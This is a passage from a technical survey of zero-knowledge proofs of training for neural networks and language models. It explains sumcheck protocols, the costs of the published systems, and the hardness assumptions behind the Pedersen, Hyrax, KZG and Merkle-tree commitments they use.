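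Suppose the inputs are $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and the weights are $(2, 1, 3, 2)$. The developer claims that the sum of the products is

$$1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 2 = 21$$

Label the four positions with two bits: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Two short formulas then give the input and the weight at position $(b_1, b_2)$:

$$X(b_1, b_2) = 1 + 2b_1 + b_2, \qquad W(b_1, b_2) = 2 + b_1 - b_2$$

At position 10, for instance, $X = 3$ and $W = 3$. The protocol works because these formulas also give answers when $b_1$ and $b_2$ are numbers other than 0 and 1. Again modulo 97, it runs as follows:

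1. The developer adds up the products over $b_2$ only, leaves $b_1$ as a variable $t$, and sends the resulting polynomial, $g_1(t) = 4 + 9t + 4t^2$.
2. The auditor checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 4 + 17 = 21$, as claimed. It then picks a random number, say 5, and computes $g_1(5) = 149 \equiv 52$.
3. The developer now has to show that 52 is the correct sum when $b_1 = 5$. It sends $g_2(t) = X(5, t) \cdot W(5, t) = 77 - 4t - t^2$.
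4. The auditor checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 77 + 72 = 149 \equiv 52$. It picks another random number, say 3, and computes $g_2(3) = 56$.
5. The auditor compares this with the actual formulas: $X(5, 3) = 14$, $W(5, 3) = 4$ and $14 \cdot 4 = 56$.

Now suppose the developer falsely claims that the sum is 22. To pass the auditor's first check, it must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22, so the polynomial cannot be the correct $g_1$. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so this one differs from $g_1$ at the auditor's random number with probability at least $95/97$. If it does, the developer has to defend another false claim in the next round. Over both rounds, the developer escapes detection with probability at most $4/97$.

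Real systems use far larger primes. The longest sumcheck in *zkLLMPoT* has 23 rounds, and a false claim passes it with probability below $2^{-248}$. Each round halves the number of terms, so thirty rounds are enough for a sum of a billion terms. The developer still has to go through all the terms to compute its polynomials.

The auditor needs $X(5,3)$ and $W(5,3)$ for the comparison, but in a proof of training the auditor is not allowed to see the inputs or the weights. The developer commits to both tables in advance, using polynomial commitments, and opens them only at the point $(5,3)$. The sumcheck reduces a claim about a huge table to a claim about one value, and the commitment guarantees that this value is correct. The polynomials that the developer sends could also leak some information, so zero-knowledge versions of the sumcheck mask them with random polynomials.

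### From one layer to a whole run

Each layer of a network passes its output to the next, so a prover can start at the last layer and work backwards. One sumcheck reduces a claim about that layer's output to a claim about its weights and a claim about its input. Its input is the previous layer's output, so the prover repeats the procedure until it reaches the data. In *zkLLMPoT*, a complete evaluation of a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters takes between 1,166 and 1,926 arguments. Training also needs proofs for the updates and for the gradients, which the program computes by going back through the layers.

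The batches must also come from the committed dataset. Training often goes through the data several times in different orders, and a dishonest developer might replace some records on a later pass. Garg and colleagues use a permutation check to prevent this. In simplified form, the auditor picks a random number $\gamma$, and the developer proves that the product of $\gamma + d_i$ over all records $d_i$ is the same for both passes. The records 3 and 5 give $(\gamma+3)(\gamma+5)$ in either order, while 3 and 6 give a different product for nearly every $\gamma$. The full version also ties each record to its declared position.

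A developer could now prove each step separately, but the auditor would have to store and check one proof per step. *zkDL* reduces this burden by stacking the matrices from different layers and steps and proving all the multiplications at once. Stacking $N$ matrices adds only about $\log_2 N$ rounds to the sumcheck. The order of the steps does not matter here because the developer has already finished the training and knows all the values.

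Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, combine the steps recursively in a system called Kaizen. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a developer can prove that it checked one. Write $c_t$ for the commitment to the weights after step $t$. The proof $\pi_t$ for that step then covers two facts:

- The weights in $c_t$ result from one correct training step on the weights in $c_{t-1}$.
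- The developer has a proof $\pi_{t-1}$ for $c_{t-1}$ that the auditor would accept.

The proof $\pi_{t-1}$ covers the previous step in the same way, and so on back to the starting weights. An auditor who checks only the last proof therefore checks the whole run. The developer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance.

Recursion works well only if checking a proof takes much less work than a training step, because every step adds a check to the prover's work. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reduced this extra work by using polynomial commitments that the prover can merge. Their prover was 43 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs and used at most 1/224 of the memory. The final proof is 1.36 MB, and a verifier can check it in 103 milliseconds, however long the training run was.

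### Published systems and their costs

Garg and colleagues built their system for logistic regression, a simple model that banks use for tasks such as credit decisions. They used MPC-in-the-head to reduce the computation needed for rounding. The developer divides the data among 512 imaginary computers, none of which can reconstruct it alone, and simulates how they would carry out the training together. The developer then commits to a record of what each computer did, and the auditor picks some of the computers at random and checks that their records are consistent with each other. As with the map colouring, each record the auditor examines is another chance to catch a cheat, but a limited number of records reveals nothing about the data. Complete records would be as long as the training computation, so the developer opens only parts of them and uses sumchecks to prove the matrix multiplications.

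The test dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each and took up 4 GB. The developer's computer spent 3,690 seconds checking the data and 518 seconds on the training. It could reuse the data checks for another model. The auditor's computer needed less than half a minute. Ordinary training on the same data took about one second, so the proof took around 4,200 times as long. The real ratio is higher, because these times leave out a preparatory phase of the protocol that the researchers did not implement.

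The Kaizen preprint gives a proving time of 22 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition neural network with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 images. *zkLLMPoT* gives Kaizen's proving time as 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, presumably from the later conference version, and lists another 218 seconds for the commitment. It also lists 328 seconds per step for ZKAudit, an auditing system, on a network with 3.5 million parameters.

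*zkDL* is much faster, taking less than a second per step for a network that also has about 10 million parameters. The comparison with Kaizen is not entirely fair, because VGG-11 applies each convolutional weight at many positions in an image, so a step takes much more work than you would expect from the number of parameters. Kaizen's proof also stays the same size for any number of steps, while proofs in *zkDL* grow slowly as steps are added.

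So far, proofs of training for large language models have mostly covered fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains only a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller matrices. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for this method, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which they estimate is about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

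The survey's own measurements of VeriLoRA are similar in absolute terms, at 253 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model and an input of 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues calculate that this is 11,100 times as long as an ordinary step, which implies that an ordinary step takes 23 milliseconds. That seems too short, because just running 2,048 tokens forward through 7 billion weights takes about $2.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations, or over 90 milliseconds at the peak speed of the A100 graphics processor they used. The lower ratio of about a thousand is therefore more plausible.

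For differential privacy, *zkLLMPoT* cites 100 hours for Confidential-DPproof (Shamsabadi et al., 2024). The model was a logistic regression with only 41,000 parameters, trained on features of small images. The auditor must stay online throughout and gets no proof that it can pass on to anyone else. Xia and colleagues report that VeriDP, a 2026 system, takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on a single processor core for networks with up to 11.2 million parameters.

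| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Correct training | About 1,000 parameters | 70 minutes, without the preparatory phase |
| Kaizen | Correct training | 10 million | 22 minutes per step, later 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | Correct training | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step |
| *zkDL* | Correct training | 10 million | Under 1 second per step |
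| VeriLoRA | Correct fine-tuning | 13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step |
| Confidential-DPproof | Differential privacy | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| VeriDP | Differential privacy | 11.2 million | 0.34–8.5 seconds per example |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Score of the finished model | 13 billion | 41–131 seconds |

The times reported in *zkLLMPoT* are sums of separate measurements and estimates, not timings of a complete proof for a real model. The paper measured individual operations, such as matrix multiplications and lookups, on artificial data, and estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. The totals were 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They cover a single text of 512 tokens, roughly a page, so a thorough test would take longer. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters,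 or about half an hour for the 13-billion-parameter model. The developer has to do this only once and can reuse the commitment in later audits.

### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues give four reasons why proofs take so much longer than the computations they cover. AI chips are designed for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The witness contains every intermediate value, so it is far larger than the model. The developer has to commit to all of this data, and also has to move it in and out of the processor's memory. For a single LoRA step of a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 TB of memory in total. VeriLoRA fits on an 80 GB graphics processor only because it handles one layer at a time.

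The survey measured six provers and found no single bottleneck. In VeriLoRA, opening commitments took 47% of the proving time with an input of 64 tokens and 26% with 2,048 tokens. Opening the fixed weights of the 7-billion-parameter model took about 11.5 seconds regardless of input length, while the time to open intermediate values grew from 6 to 55 seconds. Lookups took 27–39% of the proving time. In other provers, sumchecks or recomputing the model's values modulo the prime took the largest share.

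Memory limits what can run before speed becomes a concern. With 2,048 tokens, a LoRA step of the 13-billion-parameter model did not fit on a 40 GB graphics processor but finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB one.

The work of proving is spread over several operations, so speeding up one of them has a limited effect on the total time. The survey cites Chimera, which made sumchecks almost eight times faster on a graphics processor, but the whole proof became only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster because the commitments then took up most of the time. Of the twenty hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tried on neural networks, and those networks were all small by current standards. When they tried to improve an existing prover for language models with four software changes, its running time fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

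### The distance to a full pretraining run

None of these systems proves a full pretraining run of a large language model, the long initial training in which all the weights change. In November 2026, the largest training computation in the survey by Xia and colleagues was one LoRA step of a 13-billion-parameter model.

At 882 seconds per step, Kaizen would take about 102 days to prove 10,000 steps of training, and nearly three years to prove the 100,000 steps in the developer's claim about licensed documents. These figures are for a network with 10 million parameters that processes 16 images at a time. A developer with many machines could work on several steps at once, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. If a proof takes a thousand times as much computation as the training, then proving a run that occupied a cluster of processors for one month would occupy the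 same cluster for another 83 years.

Pretraining is also harder to prove than LoRA fine-tuning. VeriLoRA commits to the original weights once, which takes 156 to 554 seconds, and reuses the commitment at every step. In pretraining, the weights change at every step, so a system with this design would have to commit to the entire model again each time.

Governments have begun to use the total computation in a training run to decide which models need special oversight, but they have to trust developers to report it accurately. *Proposals and Challenges for Zero-Knowledge Verification of Frontier AI Training* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) notes that recent studies of AI governance consider zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical for the most advanced models. Its proposal, as Xia and colleagues summarise it, has developers commit to the computation while it is running and lets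 verifiers observe the data traffic between machines.

Committing during training and proving only some of the steps afterwards would take much less work than proving every step. One existing system for fine-tuning works similarly, but it repeats the sampled parts on trusted hardware instead of proving them. Xia and colleagues report that it slows training by 11–36% and that, for a model with 14 billion parameters, it stores 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 training examples. Nobody has yet shown how small the overhead of the commitments could become if zero-knowledge proofs replaced the trusted hardware.

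Sampling also weakens the guarantee. If the auditor checks a random 1% of the steps, a developer who tampered with 500 of them has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection, but one who tampered with a single step has a 99% chance. A single step may be enough to train on a document that the licence excludes.

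## Binding commitments and the hard problems that published systems rely on

The sumcheck protocol needs no computational assumption. A fact about polynomials limits a cheating developer's chance of success, however much computing power the developer has. Unproved assumptions usually enter at the last step, when the auditor needs a value from a table it isn't allowed to see.

In the example with inputs $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and weights $(2, 1, 3, 2)$, the true sum was 21, and the auditor finished by checking that $X(5,3) \cdot W(5,3) = 14 \cdot 4 = 56$. Suppose the developer claims 22 instead. In the first round it sends $4 + 10t + 4t^2$, whose values at 0 and 1 sum to 22. After receiving the auditor's first random number, 5, it sends $77 + t - t^2$, which also passes. The auditor's second number is 3, and the last check requires a product of 71 modulo 97. The true product is 56, so an auditor who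 knew both tables would reject the claim. But if the auditor has to trust the developer for the weights, the developer can say that $W(5,3)$ is 12. Since $14 \cdot 12 = 168 \equiv 71$, the auditor accepts a false sum.

The polynomial commitment to $W$ prevents this, because the developer cannot open the table at $(5,3)$ to anything except 4 without solving a hard problem. The problem depends on the type of commitment. Published proofs of training use Pedersen commitments (often in an arrangement called Hyrax), KZG commitments and Merkle trees.

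### Pedersen commitments

Torben Pedersen's scheme, published in 1991, uses a group of prime order and two public elements of it, $g$ and $h$. To commit to a message $m$, the developer picks a random number $r$ and computes

$$\mathrm{Com}(m; r) = g^m h^r$$

The powers of 2 modulo 23 form a group with 11 elements, small enough to work through by hand. Take $g = 2$ and $h = 8$. For the message 4 and the random number 5, the commitment is

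$$2^4 \cdot 8^5 \equiv 16 \cdot 16 = 256 \equiv 3 \pmod{23}$$

The message 7 with the random number 4 gives the same commitment:

$$2^7 \cdot 8^4 \equiv 13 \cdot 2 = 26 \equiv 3 \pmod{23}$$

A developer who published the value 3 could therefore claim later that its message was either 4 or 7. It can easily find the second opening if it knows that $8 = 2^3$, because it can then write the commitment as $2^{m + 3r}$. Message 4 with random number 5 gives the exponent $4 + 15 = 19$, and message 7 with random number 4 gives $7 + 12 = 19$. For any other message $m$, the developer can solve $m + 3r \equiv 19 \pmod{11}$ for the random number $r$.

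Conversely, anyone who has both openings can compute the discrete logarithm of $h$. If $x$ is the unknown exponent, then $4 + 5x \equiv 7 + 4x \pmod{11}$, so $x = 3$. Swapping a committed message is therefore exactly as hard as the discrete-logarithm problem, entry 14 in the catalogue. Trial and error is enough to find $x$ in a group of 11 elements, but the groups that real systems use have about $2^{255}$ elements, and the best published methods for ordinary computers would need around $2^{127}$ steps.

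If someone found a fast way to compute discrete logarithms, a developer could commit to one dataset and later open the commitment to any other. Computing the logarithm of $h$ once would be enough to reopen every commitment made with the same $g$ and $h$. The data would still stay hidden, because Pedersen commitments are perfectly hiding. For each of the 11 possible messages, exactly one random number produces the commitment 3.

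The scheme requires that nobody knows the logarithm of $h$ at the start. A developer who chose $h$ could compute it as $g^3$ and would then know that the logarithm is 3. The usual solution is to derive $h$ by hashing a public phrase, so anyone can repeat the derivation and check that $h$ did not come from a chosen exponent. This creates no secret that someone must be trusted to destroy, so Pedersen commitments need no trusted setup.

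### Hyrax: committing to a large table

A model has billions of weights, and a separate commitment to each would take up more space than the model. *zkDL* uses a version of Pedersen's scheme that commits to a whole list $m_1, \dots, m_k$ at once, with a separate group element for each position:

$$C = h^r\, g_1^{m_1} g_2^{m_2} \cdots g_k^{m_k}$$

Two different openings of $C$ would let someone write one of these group elements as a product of powers of the others. Finding such a product is the representation problem (entry 25), which Benger and colleagues list as equivalent to the discrete-logarithm problem. Committing to longer lists therefore requires no new assumption.

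Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their messages. In the small group, the message 2 with the random number 1 has the commitment $2^2 \cdot 8 = 32 \equiv 9$. Multiplying this by the earlier commitment gives $3 \cdot 9 = 27 \equiv 4$, which is the commitment to $4 + 2 = 6$ with the random number $5 + 1 = 6$.

Hyrax, a scheme from 2018, uses this property to open a table at a random point. It arranges the table as a matrix and commits to each row separately. The weights from the sumcheck example form the rows $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$. To open them at $(5, 3)$, the developer and the auditor proceed as follows, in a group of order 97:

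1. The auditor's number 5 gives the rows the multipliers $1 - 5 = -4$ and $5$. Combining the rows with these multipliers gives $-4 \cdot (2, 1) + 5 \cdot (3, 2) = (7, 6)$.
2. The auditor cannot see the rows, but it has their commitments $C_0$ and $C_1$. It computes $C_0^{-4} \cdot C_1^{5}$, which is a commitment to the combined row $(7, 6)$.
3. The auditor's number 3 gives the columns the multipliers $1 - 3 = -2$ and $3$. The developer proves that the hidden combined row, with these multipliers, adds up to $-2 \cdot 7 + 3 \cdot 6 = 4$. This is the correct value of $W(5,3)$.

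Sending the combined row in step 3 would reveal information about the weights, so *zkLLMPoT* instead uses an inner-product argument, which proves that the entries of a committed list, each multiplied by a public number, add up to a given total. Its security also relies on discrete logarithms. The opening is much shorter too, because the argument's length grows only with the logarithm of the row's length.

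The size of the whole commitment grows with the square root of the number of entries in the table, so a table with about a million entries ($2^{20}$) needs 1,024 row commitments. The whole commitment can still be large. *zkLoRA* (also called VeriLoRA; Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports commitments of 136 to 233 MB for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

Liao and colleagues describe these commitments as computationally hiding, which would make privacy depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute too. According to *zkLLMPoT*, its Hyrax-style commitments need no hardness assumption for privacy as long as the developer adds a fresh random number to every row.

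### KZG commitments and the trusted setup

A KZG commitment, which Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg introduced in 2010, is a single group element no matter how large the table is. In return, someone has to generate the public parameters with a secret number $a$ and then destroy it. The parameters are the list of powers that the attacker receives in entry 29 of the catalogue:

$$g,\ g^a,\ g^{a^2},\ \dots,\ g^{a^l}$$

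The developer encodes its data as the coefficients of a polynomial $f(X) = f_0 + f_1 X + f_2 X^2 + \dots$ of degree at most $l$. It can then compute the commitment without knowing $a$:

$$C = g^{f_0} \cdot (g^a)^{f_1} \cdot (g^{a^2})^{f_2} \cdots = g^{f(a)}$$

To prove that $f(z) = y$, the developer uses the fact that $f(X) - y$ is divisible by $X - z$ exactly when $f(z) = y$. It computes the quotient $q(X)$ and sends $\pi = g^{q(a)}$. The auditor uses a pairing, which allows one multiplication on hidden exponents, to check that

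$$e(\pi,\ g^{a - z}) = e(C \cdot g^{-y},\ g)$$

This equation means that $q(a) \cdot (a - z) = f(a) - y$. For example, if $f(X) = X^2 + 1$ and $z = 3$, then $y = 10$ and the quotient is $X + 3$. If the secret is $a = 5$, the left side is $8 \cdot 2 = 16$ and the right side is $26 - 10 = 16$.

Anyone who knew that $a = 5$ could also "prove" that $f(3) = 12$. The right side would be $26 - 12 = 14$, and $\pi = g^7$ would satisfy the check even though no polynomial quotient exists. A developer with the secret could open any commitment to any value and so prove false statements about its training. An auditor could not tell such an opening from an honest one.

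Without the secret, a developer who could open $C$ at the same point $z$ to two values $y$ and $y'$, with proofs $\pi$ and $\pi'$, could combine them to get

$$(\pi / \pi')^{1/(y' - y)} = g^{1/(a - z)}$$

This is a solution to the $l$-Strong Diffie–Hellman problem in entry 29, with $w = -z$. KZG commitments are therefore binding if that problem is hard. Most implementations don't match the catalogue entry exactly, because they use a pairing between two different groups and also publish a power of the second group's generator. The assumption is stronger than the one behind Pedersen commitments, since the problem is no harder than computing discrete logarithms and could be easier.

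Many participants can generate the parameters together so that no one person has to be trusted with the secret. The first publishes the powers of a secret $a_1$. The second uses their own secret $a_2$ to raise the $i$-th element of the list to the power $a_2^i$, which gives a list of powers of $a_1 a_2$, and so on. The final secret is the product of everyone's numbers, so nobody can reconstruct it unless all the participants keep their numbers and pool them.

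*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ZKAudit, relies on an existing trusted setup for its KZG commitments. The setup had over 75 participants and is secure if at least one of them was honest. Developers can use the same parameters for every audit. ZKAudit can also use commitments based on inner-product arguments, which need no trusted setup. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues chose KZG mostly because it makes the proofs shorter. The proof for a training step of an image-recognition network is only 9 kB with KZG.

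### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree commits to a list using only a hash function $H$. For four documents, the developer hashes each one to get $h_1, \dots, h_4$, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, is left:

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\ H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

To show that the third document belongs to the list, the developer reveals it along with $h_4$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$. The auditor can then recompute the root. For a list of a billion documents, an opening contains only about 30 hash values, or just under 1 kB at 32 bytes each.

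If a developer could open the same position to two different documents, the two calculations would start with different inputs and end with the same root. At some level, $H$ must then have produced the same output from different inputs, which is a collision. Entry 9 covers the assumption that nobody can find one. A 256-bit hash function offers at most 128 bits of security against collisions, because trying about $2^{128}$ random inputs is enough to produce one. Merkle trees do not need a trusted setup, since a hash function has no secret parameters.

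Finding one collision would do less damage than computing one discrete logarithm. The dishonest developer would have to prepare two colliding documents in advance and include one in the list. It could later swap that document for the other, but it could not reopen an old commitment to a dataset of its choice. That would require finding an input that matches a given hash value, which is usually much harder than finding any two inputs with the same hash value.

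ZKAudit uses hashes to commit to the training data and the weights. It adds a random value to the weights before hashing so that the commitment hides them. In one version, the root of a Merkle tree also determines the order in which the program processes the data. The developer cannot choose this order directly, but it could try many random values when committing and keep the root that gives the order it prefers. The main version avoids this by taking its randomness from a public, timestamped source.

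A Merkle tree only lets the developer open the entries of a list, while the sumcheck protocol needs values at random points such as $(5, 3)$. Garg and colleagues solve this with FRI. The developer treats its data as a polynomial, evaluates it at many more points than necessary and puts the results into a Merkle tree. The auditor then checks a few random positions to make sure nearly all the values come from one low-degree polynomial. To save time and space, Garg and colleagues accept a slightly weaker form of binding. The commitment ties the developer to a short list of polynomials, and every set of openings must match one of them. They attribute most of their system's speed to using hashes instead of elliptic curves.

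*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) also combines sumchecks with Merkle trees. It proves the training of recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one element at a time.

### How the errors add up in zkLLMPoT

The soundness theorem in *zkLLMPoT* shows how much of a proof's security depends on the commitment. Suppose the developer has committed to its weights $\theta$ and the auditor has then chosen the test texts. The probability $\varepsilon$ that the auditor accepts a wrong score is at most

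$$\varepsilon \le \sum_a \varepsilon_a + \varepsilon_{\text{ipa}}^{\text{tot}} + \mathrm{Adv}_{\mathbb{G}}^{\mathrm{DL}}(t)$$

The sum $\sum_a \varepsilon_a$ covers the sumchecks and lookups that make up the model's evaluation. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{ipa}}^{\text{tot}}$ covers all inner-product arguments that open commitments. The last term is the probability that an attacker with running time $t$ can compute a discrete logarithm in the group $\mathbb{G}$ and so open a commitment to a different value.

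The proof works backwards through the network from a wrong score. Either the check on the last layer accepted something false, or the developer made a false claim about that layer's weights or input. The input is the output of the previous layer, so the same reasoning applies there. Eventually the false claim must concern either the test texts, which the auditor can check directly, or a committed table, which the developer would have to open incorrectly. The probability that at least one of these failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

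The sumchecks and lookups contribute almost nothing to the total. The calculations use numbers modulo a prime of about $2^{255}$. The largest lookup involves $2^{23}$ values and a table with $2^{12}$ entries, and a false value gets through with probability below

$$2^{23} \cdot 2^{12} / 2^{255} = 2^{-220}$$

A complete proof for the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters contains fewer than $2^{11}$ sumchecks and lookups, so together they add less than $2^{-209}$ to the bound. This part holds even against a developer with unlimited computing power.

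*zkLLMPoT* assumes that the other two terms are about $2^{-128}$ each, or $2^{-127}$ together, so it gives the security level as about 127 bits. Almost all of the remaining risk therefore comes from the commitments.

An attacker's success probability $\mathrm{Adv}(t)$ grows with the running time $t$, so the figure of $2^{-127}$ does not apply to a well-funded attacker. With the best general methods, the chance of finding a discrete logarithm after $T$ operations is roughly $T^2$ divided by the size of the group. A machine performing $10^{18}$ operations a second would exceed a probability of $2^{-128}$ in under a minute, though after a year its chance would still be about one in $10^{26}$. The security level of 127 bits is reasonable in the usual sense that an attack likely to succeed needs about $2^{127}$ operations.

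Liao and colleagues give a bound of the same form for VeriLoRA, with one term each for sumchecks, lookups and the binding of the Hyrax commitments, but they do not calculate a total.

Errors also add up when a developer proves many training steps separately. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that a run with millions of steps lowers the security of ZKAudit by around 25 bits, so a proof system with 128 bits would be left with just over 100. This estimate is more sensible than another calculation in their paper, which divides the security level by the number of hashes and proofs and would leave almost no security. Five million chances to cheat make success at most five million times as likely, which lowers security by about 22 bits.

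### Which system relies on which entry

| System | Commitment | Assumption | Catalogue entry | Trusted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | FRI with Merkle trees | Collision-resistant hash | 9 | No |
| *zkDL* | Pedersen and Hyrax | Discrete logarithm | 14 | No |
| ZKAudit | Hashes for data and weights, KZG inside the proof | Collision-resistant hash, $l$-Strong Diffie–Hellman | 9 and 29 | Yes, for KZG |
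| Kaizen | Mergeable polynomial commitment, type not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| VeriLoRA | Hyrax | Discrete logarithm | 14 | No |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Pedersen in the Hyrax arrangement | Discrete logarithm | 14 | No |

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues do not name the $l$-Strong Diffie–Hellman problem, so entry 29 is based on how KZG commitments work. Garg and colleagues mention a "trusted entity" that prepares random values before the proof begins, but the developer plays this role and must prove that it did so correctly. The table's last column for VeriLoRA relies on the statement in *zkDL* that Hyrax needs no trusted setup. The abstract of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced Kaizen, mentions commitments that the prover can merge but names neither the scheme nor its assumption.

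### How far these entries support the systems

For the five systems whose commitments are clear, the 2013 catalogue already contained every hard problem they rely on for binding. Better proof techniques and faster hardware later made proofs of training possible.

Of these five systems, only the one by Garg and colleagues would remain sound if someone found an efficient algorithm for discrete logarithms. Such an algorithm would break the commitments in *zkDL*, VeriLoRA and *zkLLMPoT*. It would also let anyone recover the secret $a$ from ZKAudit's public parameters. The hashes that fix ZKAudit's data and weights would still be binding, but the proofs connecting them would no longer be sound.

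Entry 9 also gives no assurance about any particular hash function, as the SHA-1 collision showed. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest Poseidon, which was designed to require little computation inside a proof. It appeared in 2019, six years after the catalogue, and cryptographers have scrutinized it much less than SHA-2.

These systems also need more than binding. ZKAudit, VeriLoRA and the system by Garg and colleagues rely on the random oracle (entry 8) to make their proofs non-interactive. SNARKs that use KZG commitments usually need a further assumption to show that the developer knows the committed polynomial. It may resemble the knowledge-of-exponent assumption (entry 109), or the security proof may use the algebraic group model, an idealised model that the catalogue does not list. ZKAudit's guarantees hold only under assumptions like these, although Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call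 the guarantees "unconditional".

Xia and colleagues point out that the interactive part of a proof and the commitment scheme are largely independent choices. If one of the assumptions failed, a developer could therefore keep the equations and sumchecks for a training step and replace Hyrax with a hash-based commitment, though proof sizes and running times would change. To replace a proof it had already issued, the developer would need to have kept the data, settings and random seed so that it could recompute the intermediate values and commit to them again.

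## Which assumptions a proof needs in principle

The five published systems whose commitments are clear all rely on entries in the 2013 catalogue, so it is tempting to conclude that the catalogue limits what a developer can certify. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Practical proofs of training need computational assumptions.
2. These assumptions are the public-key problems that the catalogue lists.
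3. So a developer can certify only as much as the listed problems support.

The first premise is largely right. The second is wrong, and the conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true.

### A training run as an NP statement

The relevant theorems concern NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Barak defines an NP relation as a set of pairs $(x, w)$, where $x$ is a statement and $w$ is a witness whose length is at most polynomial in the length of $x$. An algorithm must be able to check in polynomial time whether a pair belongs to the set.

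The training relation of Garg and colleagues fits this definition. Someone with the whole witness could check it by recomputing both commitments, running the learning algorithm on the data and comparing the result with the committed model. The check takes about as long as the training did, but that still counts as polynomial time because the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The relation therefore gives an NP statement however many weights the model has.

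The witness seems too long for this definition, because it contains terabytes of training data while the statement contains only two 32-byte commitments. Theorists solve this by also writing the size of the run into the statement as a row of marks, one for each step, record and weight, so that a longer run has a longer statement.

A claim about a property of a run is also an NP statement if a program could check it against the witness. Examples are "every record comes from the approved list" and "the program clipped every gradient".

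### Zero knowledge for every NP statement

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof if secure commitments exist. They start from the map-colouring protocol and run $m^2$ rounds of it for a map with $m$ borders, so a cheating prover passes every round with probability at most $e^{-m}$.

The map-colouring proof extends to training runs because three-colouring is NP-complete. This means a fast procedure can turn any NP statement into a network of dots and lines that has a valid three-colouring exactly when the statement is true. The dots represent countries and the lines represent borders, although the network need not fit on a flat map.

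The procedure first breaks the check into logical operations on bits, then builds each operation out of dots. The three colours stand for "true", "false" and "neutral". A dot connected to one that is always neutral must be true or false, so it can represent a bit. An "or" of two bits $a$ and $b$ takes three new dots, each connected to the other two. The first is also connected to $a$, the second is also connected to $b$, and the third gives the result. If $a$ and $b$ are both false, the first two new dots must be true and neutral in some order, so the third must be false. If at least one bit is true, the prover can colour the third dot true.

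The verifier builds this network from the public statement. A prover who has the witness can quickly convert it into a colouring, so the developer needs no unusual computing power. The protocol also gives knowledge soundness, because an extractor that could rewind the prover and ask about every line after the same shuffle would collect the whole colouring and could work out the witness from it.

Goldreich and colleagues state their theorem for secure encryption but note that the encryption need not be public-key. Commitments are enough, and cryptographers can build those from any one-way function. Benger and colleagues' catalogue lists one-way functions as entry 1, among the basic primitives. Raising $g$ to the power $x$ is one candidate, but many others have nothing to do with the 115 hard problems in the rest of the catalogue. Barak shows that a one-way function exists if someone can generate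 puzzles together with their solutions and nobody else can solve the puzzles, because the function that turns the generator's random numbers into a puzzle is then hard to reverse. Barak also expects almost any large jumble of simple operations to be one-way, unless it has some special property such as linearity.

Nobody would prove a real training run this way, because a network with a billion lines would need $10^{18}$ rounds, each with a new commitment to every dot. More efficient protocols of the same type exist, but their proofs are still long.

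### Short arguments from hashing alone

Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, showed how to make the conversation very short. The method uses a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a highly redundant version of the witness. If the statement is false, any supposed PCP for it contains so many errors that a few random positions are likely to reveal one. The basic protocol has four messages:

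1. The auditor sends a hash function, chosen at random from a collision-resistant family.
2. The developer writes out the PCP, builds a Merkle tree over it and sends the root.
3. The auditor names a few random positions.
4. The developer opens those positions, with the hash values that connect them to the root.

The root stops the developer from making up answers to fit the questions after seeing them. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer keeps the opened values hidden and uses a second zero-knowledge protocol to prove that they would pass the auditor's check. That statement is small, so a less efficient protocol is good enough.

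The total length grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size. In a PCP with $2^{60}$ positions, an opening contains 60 hash values, or just under 2 kB. Doubling the length of the PCP adds one more hash value to each opening.

Kilian's method needs a stronger assumption than the colouring protocol does. In 1998 Daniel Simon proved that no black-box construction can turn every one-way function into a collision-resistant hash function. According to *On the Complexity of Interactive Proofs with Bounded Communication* (Goldreich and Håstad, 1997), Kilian also assumed that finding collisions takes close to exponential effort, which is more than entry 9 of the catalogue requires. Later researchers showed that ordinary collision resistance is enough for similar arguments.

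Neither result uses factoring, discrete logarithms, pairings or lattices, so the second premise is false. It is also false in practice, since the hash-based system by Garg and colleagues doesn't use them either.

### Why secrecy requires one-way functions

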